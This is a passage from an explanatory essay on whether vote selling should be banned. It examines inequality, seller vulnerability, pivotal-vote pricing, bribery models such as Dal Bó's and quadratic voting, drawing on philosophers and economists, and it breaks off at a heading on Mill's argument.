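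They also point out that under Taylor's prices, a rich person who sells a vote gets $10,000, as much as a poor person's total wealth, while a poor person gets a dollar. The original complaint was that vote markets turn economic inequality into political inequality. Under Taylor's prices, some citizens would also receive ten thousand times as much as others for their one vote.

The result depends heavily on the relative sizes of the classes. If the poor, middle and rich classes were in a ratio of four to three to three, a package would cost $30,154, and even fewer people could afford one.

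On these figures, Taylor's market would come close to shutting out the poor, but not the middle class. A middle-class voter could buy a package with about 2% of her wealth. Six packages, enough for a majority, would cost $61,818. The 60 middle-class voters could raise this by paying about $1,030 each, but the 30 poor voters would have to pay about $2,060 each, a fifth of what they own. A single rich person could pay the whole sum with 0.06% of their wealth.

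Taylor would reply that rival buyers must have equal budgets, so one rich person could not buy all the votes unopposed. But his rule requires only two rivals. Archer, Engelen and Ivanković imagine two parties that represent the rich, the Conservatives and the Liberals, and a Socialist party that represents the poor and has no money. The Conservatives and Liberals compete on equal terms, as Taylor requires, and a poor voter who needs the money must sell to one of them. A rich party could even split into two nearly identical parties to satisfy the rule.

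Requiring every party to have the same budget is the obvious fix, but unless that budget is small, the Socialists may be unable to raise it and so unable to compete. If all 90 poor and middle-class voters gave half their wealth to a party, they would raise $15.15 million. One rich donor could match that with about 15% of their fortune. Archer, Engelen and Ivanković give the total as $151.5 million and say it would take three rich donors to match it. Their total is ten times too high, and the correct figure strengthens their case.

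### Can a market be both fair and useful?

Further rules could solve this problem. The state could let only parties buy votes, cap donations or party budgets, or fund the parties itself. Archer, Engelen and Ivanković agree that enough restrictions would stop the rich from dominating the market, but argue that they would also remove most of the advantages that Freiman claims for it.

Freiman wanted strong preferences to count for more. With fixed prices, a sale shows only that the seller values her vote at less than, say, $50. If only parties may buy, a citizen who cares intensely about the result cannot buy any votes. The packages can also prevent people from selling. If only two of the ten rich voters want to sell, nobody can put together more than two packages, so at least 24 of the 30 poor voters will be unable to sell, however little they care about the election.

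He also wanted trades that leave both sides better off. In Taylor's market, voters sell to the party they like best, so parties often pay for votes they would have received anyway. They may also gain votes from people who would have stayed at home, but rivals with the same budgets can do the same, so the parties spend money and may end up in roughly the same electoral position as before.

Voters would gain some liberty, since they could now sell their votes. But if taxes paid for the parties' budgets, other citizens would have to finance the purchases, and if the budgets were small, few people would find a buyer.

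This is a convincing case against Taylor's scheme. Archer, Engelen and Ivanković want to conclude more generally that the better a vote market avoids domination by the rich, the less it will achieve. But they have tested only one design, and they leave it to defenders to come up with a better one.

Freiman's cap on the number of votes is simpler and might do better. Suppose the same 100 voters could trade at any price, but nobody could buy more than one vote. If each of the ten rich voters bought a vote from a poor one, each group would have 20 votes. On average, a rich person would have three times as much voting power as a poor one. But the rich would be far from a majority, and people with strong views would have some chance to act on them.

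The dilemma is therefore better seen as a trade-off. A low cap allows a little inequality and a little benefit, and raising it increases both. Someone who fears only domination might accept a low cap, but someone who believes in equal opportunity for influence would object if even one poor person sold her vote because she needed the money.

Voting systems can also let strong preferences count without using money. *Impartiality and democracy* describes systems in which every voter receives the same number of vote credits and spreads them over several issues. A voter with ten credits and five questions on the ballot could put two credits on each or save most of them for the question she cares about most. In one version, quadratic voting, each extra vote on the same question takes more credits than the last, so one vote takes one credit, two take four and three take nine. Its inventors first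 proposed that people buy these votes with money, which would have favoured the rich, but the version with credits avoids this because nobody can buy or sell them.

Credits of this kind would not give anyone cash, so they would not provide everything Freiman wants from a vote market. But they weaken his argument from intensity, which was the best reason for tolerating some inequality. They also help clarify the inequality argument, which gives no reason to object when voters give up influence over one question to gain influence over another.

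### What if everyone were equally rich?

Taylor accepts that the inequality argument would not apply in a society with only minor differences in wealth, because richer citizens could not use their money to dominate poorer ones.

Political power could still become very unequal. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) mathematically models a committee whose members buy votes from one another before deciding between two options. In a three-member example, getting her way is worth 10 to Maud, 12 to Mary and 30 to Eve. None of them knows which option the others prefer. The price of a vote settles at 3. At that price Maud offers to sell, Eve offers to buy, and Mary is equally likely to do either. Only one vote changes hands, but whoever buys it has two of the three votes and decides alone.

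The same thing happens in larger committees. Whenever members trade votes in the model, one of the two members with the most at stake ends up with a bare majority of the votes. When Casella and colleagues ran such markets in a laboratory, a single person gained control less often than the model predicted. But this became more common as participants gained experience, reaching 80% in the later rounds of the smaller markets.

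The person in control also doesn't always care enough to justify the result. If Eve's stake were 15 instead of 30, the trades would be the same, and she could still defeat Maud and Mary even if both opposed her with a combined stake of 22. Under the model's main assumptions, a vote market does worse than ordinary majority voting once the committee is large enough.

The model separates the two kinds of equality, although a national electorate is very different from a small committee and one citizen is unlikely to buy half the votes in a country. If Maud, Mary and Eve are equally wealthy, they can all afford to bid, so it is hard to say that they lack an equal opportunity for influence. Yet two of them may still have to obey a decision that the third made alone. Equal wealth therefore does more to answer the complaint about opportunity than the complaint about domination.

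Equal wealth might not last. Someone who controlled a majority of votes could vote for contracts and subsidies that made her rich, then use the money to buy the next election. Large organisations could outbid individuals even if all their members had the same income. Equal wealth would remove the concern about rich buyers only if a society prevented both.

Satz makes a different objection, that even an ideal market in votes would distort the rule of one person, one vote. If one millionaire sold a vote to another, they would break that rule, though neither would be using greater wealth to gain power over the poor.

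Wealth is far from equal in every existing country, so the inequality argument remains a strong reason for the ban wherever vote selling is now illegal. But the argument concerns the overall pattern of sales and doesn't show that each sale is wrong. If Natalie is no richer than Mary, buying Mary's vote for $100 doesn't shift power towards the rich. A law that allowed people to sell their votes only to buyers poorer than themselves would remove the advantage of wealth, at least if officials could stop the rich from using poor people as agents. Anyone who would still object to that law must have another reason for opposing vote sales.

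## The vulnerability argument: poor and poorly informed sellers

Vote selling may also be bad for the sellers. A seller may need money so badly that she will take almost any offer, or she may not understand what she is giving up. This objection does not depend on what buyers do with the votes, so it would apply even if rival buyers cancelled each other out and the election result did not change.

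### Satz's four tests

In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, Satz (2010) proposes four tests for a noxious market. Two tests, weak agency and vulnerability, concern the condition of the people who trade, and the other two concern the harm the market does. A market that does very badly on even one test may be noxious, but Satz sets no exact threshold.

| Test | A market does badly if | Satz's example |
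|---|---|---|
| Weak agency | people trade without understanding the goods or the consequences, or others trade on their behalf | A woman who has never been pregnant agrees to bear a child and give it up |
| Vulnerability | one side is desperate or needs the trade far more than the other, or an urgently needed good has few suppliers | A very poor person sells an asset at a fire-sale price |
| Extreme harm to individuals | it leaves people without the minimum of welfare or control that a decent life requires | Grain prices rise so high that some people starve |
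| Extreme harm to society | it undermines the conditions people need to deal with one another as equals | Child labourers grow up unable to claim their rights |

In Satz's view, a vote market always does extreme harm to society by damaging citizens' equal standing. But this harm falls on citizens in general and does not depend on whether the sellers are poor.

A seller's vulnerability depends on her circumstances, above all poverty. A dentist who sells her vote to pay for a better holiday can turn down a low offer, while someone who cannot afford dinner may have to accept it.

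Weak agency is harder to assess because Satz uses the term broadly. A voter probably understands what she is selling better than a first-time surrogate mother does, and she will have another vote at the next election. She may not know what the buyer's candidate plans to do, or what her neighbours are getting for their votes. But many people who vote without payment also know little about the candidates, and publishing the prices would help sellers compare offers. Satz also counts serious effects on people outside the trade as a failure of agency, but Freiman's example of Sally showed that unpaid votes can have such effects too.

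Selling a vote rarely does the seller extreme harm. She loses a very small share in one decision, whereas a kidney seller loses an organ. Many sales together could elect a government that leaves poor people destitute, but those who refused to sell would suffer just as much.

An argument about sellers therefore depends mainly on the test of vulnerability, which may not be enough. Brouwer (2014), in *Discussing Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, observes that few people object to a fruit market with honest prices just because some of its customers are very poor. He reports the philosopher Rutger Claassen's view that weak agency and vulnerability make a market noxious only when they lead to extreme harm. If so, the weak agency and vulnerability of vote sellers add little to the case for a ban. But Satz thinks a fire sale can be objectionable even if the seller gains from it, because only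 desperation would make anyone accept the price. Brouwer agrees that such cases exist but complains that her tests do not show how to recognise them.

### A hungry voter and a single buyer

Suppose Grace has no money for food until next week. If she had enough to eat, she would not sell her vote for less than $40, but because she is hungry, she would accept as little as $10. The only buyer is the local party agent, who would pay up to $60. If he knows she would accept $10, he can offer her $12, and she will take it.

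The price is low because Grace is hungry and the agent has no competition. If she had food, he would have to offer at least $40. If a rival buyer would also pay up to $60, the two would bid the price towards $60 even if Grace were still hungry. Satz's vulnerability test covers urgently needed goods with few suppliers, and here that good is cash.

Grace is better off with $12 than with nothing, but the complaint is that the agent exploited her by using her hunger to get an unfair price, even though they both accepted it. *Satz' Account of Noxious Markets* (Hicks 2013) quotes a draft definition of exploitation by the philosopher Hallie Liberto. In her definition, the victim would not have accepted the terms without some vulnerability to the exploiter, and that vulnerability is part of what makes the exploiter's gain wrong. A fair price for a vote is hard to determine exactly, but the $40 Grace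 would have asked for if she had not been hungry is a reasonable guide.

Coercion involves a threat. If Grace's landlord tells her to vote for the mayor or move out, refusing him will leave her worse off than she was before he spoke to her. If she refuses the agent, she will be no hungrier than before. Sandel's "argument from coercion" covers both sellers who face threats and sellers driven by poverty, but the two problems need different remedies, because a law against threats would not address the agent's offer of $12.

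Exploitation also differs from defective consent, which is consent that does not count because the person was misled, ignorant or under duress. *Exploitation, Criminalization, and Pecuniary Trade in the Organs of Living People* quotes Kate Greasley, a firm opponent of organ sales, as saying that consent as such is not her real concern. An opponent of vote sales can likewise accept that Grace knew what she was doing and still blame the agent.

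An offer may carry an unstated threat. *Soft Coercion and the Secret Ballot*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, imagines Big Johnny, a powerful man with a sinister reputation. Everybody in town knows he wants the mayor to win again. If he offered Grace $12, she might be afraid to refuse. *Does Vote Buying Undermine Confidence in Ballot Secrecy* found, in a survey experiment in Mexico, that simply receiving goods from a candidate made voters less confident in the integrity of the ballot. Someone who thinks the party can find out how she voted has more reason to fear disobeying it.

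### Would a ban help the seller?

The main reply to the vulnerability argument is that a ban makes poor people who would choose to sell their votes worse off by their own standards, and that overruling them for their own good would be paternalistic. If the police arrest the agent before he reaches Grace, for example, she keeps her vote and goes hungry. Rippon (2014), in *Imposing Options on People in Poverty*, describes the same reply in the debate over organ sales but rejects it.

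Satz's view of remedies supports much of this reply. She thinks the remedy should match what makes a market noxious. If people lack information, the government may need to provide it. If they are vulnerable, it may need to redistribute income or give them another source of what they need. By this reasoning, Grace should get food or money. Satz also warns that simply banning a noxious market often drives its problems underground. Her case for banning vote sales depends mainly on the harm to society.

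Another remedy is to require a fair price. If the law set a minimum of $40, the agent would still buy Grace's vote, and she would receive $28 more. The government would have to set the minimum carefully, because at $70 the agent would not buy, and Grace would be in the same position as under a ban.

A better price would leave another problem. As Bowen notes, a person may prefer the money to her vote out of economic necessity, even if she cares a great deal about who wins. Suppose Grace would have refused $500 if she had had enough to eat. With two rival buyers, she might get $60, five times what the agent offered, but selling would still make her look as if she hardly cared about the result. This weakens Freiman's claim that a vote market would let strong preferences count. An adequate income would deal with both problems, because Grace could refuse to sell and still eat. Researchers in Brazil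 have tested whether making poor households less vulnerable weakens the trade in votes.

The reply is convincing if the only concern is Grace's welfare. A government that bans the sale and gives her nothing leaves her worse off, and a fine would hurt her further. Someone who wants a ban to protect poor sellers should at least want it to punish only the buyers.

### When the option itself does harm

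The reply assumes that being allowed to sell cannot hurt Grace, since she can always say no. According to *Dworkin on Choice*, a page of Pomona College course notes, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin denies that having more choices is always better. An extra option might leave a person worse off in at least two ways.

A seller might choose to sell her vote and regret the results. In *Autonomy, Vote Buying, and Constraining Options*, Taylor defines a constraining option as one that, if chosen, would probably leave a person less able to exercise her autonomy in future. He argues that selling a vote in a legal market would be such an option, and so rejects Freiman's appeal to autonomy. Taylor (2002) had already discussed constraining options in connection with transplants in *Autonomy, Constraining Options, and Organ Sales*.

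A seller does give up some say over the laws she will have to live under. But if Grace sells one vote in a national election, the sale will almost certainly not change the result or her freedom afterwards. If she spends the $12 on food, she may be better able to run her life next week than if she had gone hungry. Taylor's description fits better if Grace sells her votes for the next twenty years, or if so many of her neighbours sell theirs that politicians start to ignore people like her.

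The option to sell might also hurt someone who never wants to use it. Rippon makes this argument about organs. He worries that if kidneys were legal to sell, other people would expect those in financial trouble to sell them, though he does not say that selling a kidney is bad in itself. Damgaard Thaysen and Sønderholm (2024), in *Organ Markets, Options, and an Over-Inclusiveness Objection*, illustrate the point with a Ferrari. Its owner cannot normally declare bankruptcy and keep it, and it counts against her if she applies for means-tested benefits. In a legal organ market, a spare kidney might be treated the same way.

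Suppose votes sell for $60, and the benefits office treats that sum as money Grace could have had. It cuts her payment by $60 in the month of the election, whether or not she sells. Grace never wanted to sell her vote, but keeping it now leaves her $60 poorer than she would have been under a ban.

Private pressure could work in a similar way. Satz imagines a ship that offers cheaper tickets to passengers who give up their place in a lifeboat. Employers could require their staff to travel on these tickets, so she thinks people should not be able to sign away certain rights. If votes were for sale, an employer could make selling one a condition of a job, and a landlord could ask for one in place of part of the rent. Grace's family might ask why she had turned down money they all needed. Under a ban, she can tell her employer, landlord or family that the sale is illegal.

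Damgaard Thaysen and Sønderholm accept that new options create pressure, but they think Rippon's argument proves too much. They imagine Miguel, an unemployed man in Acapulco who cannot legally work in the United States. If he could legally take a farm job in California, his friends might become less willing to support him, and he might lose unemployment benefits if he refused to go. Two years of the work would also be riskier than having a kidney removed. American crop workers had about a 1 in 4,800 chance of dying on the job in 2020, while kidney removal kills about 1 patient in 3,000. Yet few people would say that Miguel is better off because American immigration law keeps him out. They think the real problem is means-testing, which pushes poor people to sell whatever they legally can.

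Rippon says organs differ from most other goods because selling them risks the seller's life and because controlling one's own body is important. Neither reason applies to votes. But he also says that in ordinary markets the benefits outweigh the pressure, and vote markets seem to do worse on this comparison. The job in California could transform Miguel's life, while selling her vote would buy Grace a few meals every few years. If her landlord pressured her into selling, she would also lose a vote she could have used to support stronger rights for tenants.

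The pressure to sell might be small because the sums are small. A creditor who is owed $5,000 may not bother about $60. Gerald Dworkin, despite his doubts about extra choices, points out that American women may legally sell their eggs to infertile couples, and that it is not clear they face significant pressure to do so. How much pressure a legal vote market would create is a factual question, and the answer probably depends on how much power employers and landlords already have over poor voters.

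### A ban or protection from pressure?

Narrower rules could prevent some of this pressure. A government could tell benefits offices and bankruptcy courts to ignore the value of a vote, and it could forbid employers and landlords to ask for one. Organ donation has more elaborate safeguards. In England, an independent assessor trained to recognise coercion interviews living kidney donors, and *An Even Fairer Exchange* suggests that compulsory waiting periods could further protect paid donors. But interviewing millions of vote sellers before every election would be impractical, and each interview might cost more than the vote.

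Rules for benefits offices would probably work. Rules for landlords would be harder to enforce because a tenant who fears eviction may not report her landlord, and officials cannot supervise what families say at home. A general ban on buying votes would give Grace a simple reason to refuse, although it would not protect her from someone willing to break the law. A secret ballot would often help her more, because she could promise her vote to the landlord and then vote as she pleased. A vote market that let buyers check how sellers had voted would remove that protection, because the landlord could use the same proof as the agent.

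The argument from pressure is therefore a good reason to keep ballots secret and not to enforce contracts for votes. It also gives some support to banning vote buying, mainly where poor voters depend heavily on a few powerful people. It gives almost no support to punishing sellers, since they may be the people under pressure.

Much of the vulnerability argument does not apply to sellers who are financially comfortable. The dentist can hold out for a good price or keep her vote. If she works for a large company, her employer may still be able to pressure her because, as Satz observes, employers can generally replace workers more easily than workers can find new jobs. A dentist with her own practice and plenty of savings does not face that pressure. If she sells her vote to the highest of several bidders and spends the money on wine, her own situation gives no one a reason to object.

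## Why single votes sell for less than they are worth together

A dentist who sells her vote to the highest bidder and spends the money on wine has made a sensible bargain. But if everyone in the country does the same, they may all end up much worse off than if nobody had sold. This objection to vote sales depends on how little a single vote is worth to the person who casts it, so it would still apply in a society of well-informed citizens with equal wealth.

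### The price of one vote

Suppose 1,000,001 people are voting on a proposal that would cost each of them $1,000. A company that would profit from it offers to buy votes. One voter, who would otherwise vote No, cares only about the result and her own money. She wants to know the lowest price she can accept without making herself worse off.

Selling costs her nothing unless it changes the result, and it can do that only if the other 1,000,000 votes split exactly evenly. Hers is then a pivotal vote, meaning that the other side would have won without it. She should therefore accept any offer greater than:

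chance of being pivotal × loss if the wrong side wins

Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, apply the same rule to the members of a committee.

Her chance of being pivotal depends on how she expects the others to vote. Suppose she thinks each of them is as likely to vote Yes as No. Two other voters can vote in four equally likely ways, and they tie in two of them, so her chance is one half. With four other voters, it is three in eight. For a large even number n of other voters, it is about √(2/(πn)). When n is 1,000,000, her chance is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250, and her price is 80 cents.

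The company needs 500,001 votes, which cost about $400,000. If the proposal passes, the voters together lose $1 billion. For another $8,000 or so, the company can buy 10,000 spare votes, so that no single seller can stop the proposal by refusing. A seller who refuses still loses her $1,000 and also goes without the 80 cents.

The gap between $400,000 and $1 billion comes from a voting externality. If the seller's vote is pivotal, she loses $1,000 and everyone else loses $1 billion in total, but only her own loss affects the price she asks. She would therefore accept 80 cents for a vote whose sale has a 1 in 1,250 chance of costing other people $1 billion, which is an expected cost of $800,000.

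Larger electorates are even cheaper to buy, relative to what their voters stand to lose. With a hundred times as many voters, each voter's chance of being pivotal falls to a tenth of what it was, so a vote sells for 8 cents. A majority then costs about $4 million, while the voters' total loss rises to $100 billion.

The assumption of an even split may overstate the price of a vote. If each of the million others had a 51% chance of voting No, a tie would be so unlikely that she should sell for almost nothing. But voters don't usually know each other's leanings that precisely. If she thought the Yes share could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, with every share equally likely, her chance of being pivotal would be about 1 in 100,000 and her price would be a cent.

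The company also benefits from the assumptions that it can check how people vote, that it has no rival, and that the voters cannot bargain as a group. If 500,001 of them formed a union that sold all their votes or none, its decision would settle the result, so it could demand $1,000 for each member. But the members would have to stop one another from selling privately, and in a group that large they would probably fail.

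The most important assumption is that she cares only about who wins, not about how she votes. Many people would want to be paid for voting against their convictions even if they knew their vote would make no difference. If she wanted $20 for that, her price would be $20.80, and a majority would cost about $10.4 million, which is 26 times as much as before but still only about 1% of what the voters would lose.

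The $20 also does not shrink as the electorate grows. With 100 million voters, her interest in the result would add only 8 cents to her price, and her reluctance to vote against her convictions would account for the rest. A large electorate is therefore expensive to buy mostly because voters care about voting as they think right, and a buyer can save money by looking for people who care little about this.

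### A bribe that costs three cents

A buyer who can write more complicated contracts may pay even less. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, imagines three neighbours who jointly own a green space and decide by majority vote whether to sell it. A developer who wants to build houses on it offers a very low price. Suppose the sale would leave each neighbour $10,000 worse off. Before the vote, the developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting Yes, plus $10,000 if that vote decides the outcome.

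Each neighbour can work out what he would gain or lose in every case:

| How the other two vote | If he votes No | If he votes Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both No | Nothing changes | He gains a penny |
| One Yes, one No | Nothing changes | He loses $10,000 from the sale and receives $10,000.01 |
| Both Yes | He loses $10,000 | He loses $10,000 and receives a penny |

Each neighbour is a penny better off voting Yes whatever the others do, so all three vote Yes. Because two votes would have been enough, nobody's vote was pivotal. The developer keeps her word by paying three cents, and the neighbours lose $30,000.

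The neighbours could promise one another beforehand to vote No, but each would still gain a penny by breaking his promise. If one neighbour owned the land alone, he would refuse anything less than $10,000. Dal Bó's example shows that a group can be far easier to corrupt than one person, although people often give decisions to committees because they expect the opposite.

The trick depends on the voting rules and on what the developer can offer. In Dal Bó's model, with the same $10,000 loss, the least she must spend to be sure of winning changes as follows:

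| Change to the example | Approximate cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| The sale needs all three votes | $30,000 |
| She can offer only a fixed sum for each Yes vote | $20,000 |
| The ballot is secret, so she can pay only if the sale passes | $20,000 |
| Each neighbour would also pay $1,000 to avoid voting Yes | $3,000 |
| Any neighbour may insist, after hearing her offer, that the sale needs all three votes | $30,000 |

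The neighbours could also protect themselves by signing a contract under which anyone who votes Yes must pay the other two. Legislators can rarely make such contracts, but Dal Bó suggests that a disciplined political party can serve a similar purpose. A second buyer can defeat the trick too, although the trick may still work if entering costs a rival even a small amount.

The developer must also convince the neighbours that she could pay $20,000 if exactly two of them voted Yes. This seems easier to do in a committee or a legislature than among a million strangers. But a buyer in a national election would hardly need the extra promise, because voters already know that their votes are very unlikely to decide the result.

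Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that a buyer can exploit the same weakness with fixed payments alone. In their example, converted into dollars, each of three committee members would lose between nothing and $10,000 if a proposal passed, and only he knows how much. If the buyer approaches just two of them, each knows the proposal needs his vote, so she must offer each of them $10,000 to be certain of success. If she approaches all three, about $2,963 each is enough, and her total cost falls from $20,000 to less than $9,000.

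The third bribe lowers the price because each member might now be unnecessary. Suppose members accept if they would lose less than $6,667 and refuse otherwise. A member right at that limit has a 4 in 9 chance of being pivotal, so he expects to lose $2,963 by voting Yes. No other limit gives a higher figure, so a slightly larger bribe wins over everyone. When members vote simultaneously and receive equal bribes, Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the cheapest plan is to bribe at least about 1.5 times as many members as the proposal needs, or the whole committee if it is smaller than that. The buyer should bribe more members when their possible losses vary more, and in some cases should bribe everyone even in a large committee.

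### Paying now or promising later

Competition between buyers may help voters much less when each buyer needs a majority. It seemed to help Grace, the hungry voter, because two agents who each wanted her vote would bid up its price. In *Vote Buying: General Elections*, Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008) compare two kinds of competition between parties. In one, parties promise benefits to particular voters and must deliver them only if they win. In the other, they buy votes up front and pay whether they win or lose.

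One of their examples, again converted into dollars, has three voters. The first two prefer party X, by $3,100 and $2,100, and the third strongly prefers party Y. Winning is worth $2,200 to X and $4,200 to Y. Y needs one more vote, and the second voter is the cheapest to win over.

If the parties may only make promises, Y must offer the second voter $2,100 more than X does. X can raise its own promise in reply. Once X has promised her about $2,100, Y would have to promise more than the $4,200 that winning is worth to it. Y therefore gives up, X wins, and the voter gets about $2,100.

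If the parties may buy votes, Y begins by offering a cent for each of two votes. Both parties know that Y would pay up to $2,100 a vote and X no more than $1,100, so X would lose the bidding and might still have to pay for a useless vote. X therefore makes no offer, and Y wins for two cents.

A party that expects to lose can keep raising the payments it promises voters, because it will only owe them if it wins, and this forces the winner to promise a lot. When parties pay for votes up front, the loser has to pay too, so the weaker party stays out. Each voter assumes that her vote will not be pivotal, so she sells to the highest bidder regardless of which party she prefers. The party that values office more therefore wins, even if most voters prefer its opponent.

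The model assumes that each party knows, at least roughly, how much the other would pay. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky think that if the parties were unsure, there would probably also be outcomes in which both bid seriously and voters received substantial sums. The two-cent election is therefore an extreme case, but the two kinds of payment would differ even if nobody were poor or badly informed.

Stock prices give some support to the idea that votes are cheap. Some companies issue two kinds of shares that differ mainly in whether their owners may vote. An investor can acquire votes without a stake in the company by buying voting shares and selling borrowed non-voting shares, and the votes cost the difference in price. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky cite evidence that the two kinds generally sell for similar amounts, even though a voting share carries the right to vote in every future election,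 not just the next one.

This is only indirect evidence about political elections. Shareholders mostly want the same thing, a profitable company, and may see little reason to pay for votes when nobody is fighting for control. The theory of pivotal votes predicts a low price, but we would also expect one if most shareholder votes were uncontroversial.

Freiman asks why a candidate may offer a subsidy but not cash. The difference between a purchase and a promise suggests an answer. Kochin and Kochin (1998), in *When Is Buying Votes Wrong?*, argue that the rules against buying individual votes protect voters from having to approve proposals that leave each of them worse off. Voters assign their votes to representatives who trade on their behalf, rather than selling the votes themselves.

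The referendum example shows why this might help. Suppose the same million voters elect eleven representatives, and each representative demands compensation for everyone in her district. Each district loses about $91 million if the proposal passes. If each of the other ten representatives is equally likely to vote either way, a representative has about a one in four chance of being pivotal. She would ask for about $22 million, and the six votes needed to pass the proposal would cost about $134 million, compared with $400,000 for individual citizens' votes.

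The $134 million figure assumes a faithful representative, and it is still far below the $1 billion that the voters would lose. A representative who cared only about her own $1,000 loss would sell her vote for about $250. Kochin and Kochin's argument therefore supports a ban on bribing representatives as well as a ban on buying votes from citizens. It also answers the charge of paternalism better than the argument about desperate sellers does, because a citizen can want the ban for her own benefit. A citizen who would accept 80 cents for her vote if sales were legal would be $999.20 better off if nobody could sell.

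### Do prices show who cares most?

Freiman hopes that a vote market would let people with strong preferences outbid people with weak ones. The model by Casella and colleagues shows how such a market can instead produce a dictatorship, in which whoever buys votes ends up controlling the committee. Unlike half a loaf of bread, extra votes that fall short of a majority may be worth nothing. In the model, a member therefore either tries to buy enough votes to decide alone or sells her own.

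The market gives power to someone who cares a great deal, but how much everyone else cares doesn't affect the outcome. In a committee of 501 people who are equally likely to favour either side, majority rule gives a member the result she wants about 51.8% of the time. If one member, chosen without regard to which side she favours, decides for everybody, an average member gets her way only 50.1% of the time. The market does better than majority rule only if the member who cares most has roughly 20 times as much at stake as a typical member.

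Casella and colleagues ran their laboratory markets with students at the California Institute of Technology, in committees of five and nine. Each student knew how much she would earn if her side won but not what the others would earn, and the committee had two minutes to trade before voting. One of the two students with the most at stake gained a majority of the votes in 62.5% of rounds in the smaller committees, but in only 10% of rounds in the larger ones, where a student had to buy four votes to get a majority. Prices started well above the model's predictions and fell as the students gained experience.

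The researchers compared the results with what majority voting without trade would have achieved on average. Trading did significantly better in one of the eight markets and significantly worse in four. It did worse whenever several members had large amounts at stake, and better, or about as well, when one or two had much more at stake than the rest. The experiment shows that people can lose from a vote market even when they all start with the same money, though a few minutes of trading among students is weak evidence about national elections.

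These committees had no predictable majority, but Casella and Turban (2012), in *Democracy Undone. Systematic Minority Advantage in Competitive Vote Markets*, study electorates in which everyone knows how many people are on each side. They find that the voter on each side who cares most about the outcome tries to buy a majority of all the votes, while everyone else offers to sell. The buyer on the majority side has to buy votes from her own allies because they would otherwise sell to her opponent.

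In a large electorate, the two are equally likely to succeed, so the minority wins about half the time, whether it is 40% of voters or 10%. If it is 10%, majority rule gives 90% of voters the result they want, while the market gives it to only 50% on average. This happens even though the model sets no limit on what voters can spend.

Control of the whole electorate is also cheap. In Casella and Turban's simplest case, if the second-largest stake among 1,000,001 voters is $1,000, a vote sells for about a fifth of a cent and a majority for about $1,000. A majority therefore costs roughly what the voter with that stake would pay to win, however much the outcome matters to the others.

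These results do not refute every version of the intensity argument. Casella and Turban mostly assume that the two sides care equally strongly on average, whereas Freiman worries about minorities that care much more than the majority. Casella and Turban's main result does not apply to Umbers's example, in which every supporter of D had a hundred times as much at stake as any supporter of C. They accept that a market might do better than majority rule if the minority's preferences were sufficiently stronger than the majority's. Freiman also suggests a cap on purchases, which would prevent any single buyer from acquiring a majority.

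The economists Tomas Philipson and James Snyder reach a much more favourable result by changing how people trade. In the model in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in an Organized Vote Market* (1996), a specialist directs all the trading. Whenever anyone buys votes in this model, the outcome is Pareto superior to the outcome without trade, meaning at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off.

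In Umbers's example, where an ordinary market would pay only 501 of C's supporters, a central organiser could in principle insist on a deal that compensated all 5,501. But to run such a market for a national election, the organiser would need to be honest and know a great deal about what each voter stood to lose. Philipson and Snyder give a reason to think vote trading can benefit everyone, but little reason to expect that it will when citizens buy and sell votes on their own.

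### Can quadratic prices repair the market?

Quadratic voting with money rather than credits is another way to stop one person from buying a majority. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, propose that citizens buy votes from the state and pay the square of the number they buy, so that ten votes might cost $100 and a thousand votes $1 million. The state then divides the money equally among voters.

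Posner and Weyl give the example of a town deciding whether to build a park. The park is worth $100 to each of 10,000 residents, while 11,000 others would each pay $2 to avoid it. The majority votes against the park, although the town as a whole would gain $978,000 from it.

Under quadratic voting, a resident buys votes until any more would cost her more than they are worth to her. The price of an extra vote rises in proportion to the number she already has, so someone with 50 times as much at stake buys about 50 times as many votes. If each opponent bought a tenth of a vote, each supporter would buy about five, and the park would win by roughly 50,000 votes to 1,100. If the price were fixed, a person who found one extra vote worth buying might well want thousands.

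The rising price makes dictatorship expensive, since one person who wanted 500,001 votes would have to pay about $250 billion. But she could get a thousand votes for $1,000 instead of $1 million by giving a thousand friends a dollar each to buy one vote for her. Quadratic voting would still need a rule against paying other people for their votes, and a way to enforce it.

Posner and Weyl argue that their system would produce fairer results than existing elections and that the usual reasons for the taboo on vote buying do not apply to it. They are right that it avoids the problem of the 80-cent vote, because citizens keep their own votes when others buy more. But the system measures how strongly people feel by how much they will pay, and a rich person will pay more than a poor person who feels just as strongly.

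Eguia and Xefteris, in *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms*, calculate how large this effect could be. They assume that an extra dollar matters half as much to a person who is twice as rich. An American household with an income of $142,000, higher than 80% of household incomes in 2019, would then have about five times as much influence as an equally concerned household with $28,000. In a large society with fortunes like those in Taylor's example, a voter with $100 million would have 10,000 times as much influence as one with $10,000.

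A steeper price would reduce this advantage. If the cost of votes rose with the fourth power of their number, so that two votes cost $16 and three cost $81, the richer American household would have only about 1.7 times as much influence as the poorer one. Each supporter of the park would buy about 3.7 times as many votes as each opponent, so the park would still be built.

But a steeper price reduces the influence of both wealth and strong feelings. Suppose only 2,000 residents wanted the park, at $100 each. Together they would still value it at $200,000, compared with $22,000 for the 11,000 opponents. They would win with quadratic prices but lose with fourth-power prices. As the price becomes steeper still, the system approaches ordinary majority rule. Eguia and Xefteris prove that in large societies, under fairly general conditions, the effect of a price list depends on how steeply the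 price rises for very small purchases, so a more elaborate list would not avoid this trade-off.

The state could instead charge richer people more for the same number of votes. In the American example, the household with $142,000 would pay about five times as much as the one with $28,000. In theory this would remove the effect of wealth and leave only the effect of how strongly people feel. But the state would have to know how rich everyone was and how much an extra dollar mattered to them, and Eguia and Xefteris accept that such adjustments are not always plausible.

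## The corruption argument: the vote as a public trust

Imagine a society where everyone is equally rich, nobody is desperate for money and the law stops any buyer from acquiring a majority of votes. A woman there sells her vote for $50 without changing the result. According to the corruption argument, she has still done something wrong, because she was not entitled to use her vote for her own profit. On this view, a voter is a kind of official, and an official who takes money for a decision is corrupt.

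### Mill's argument

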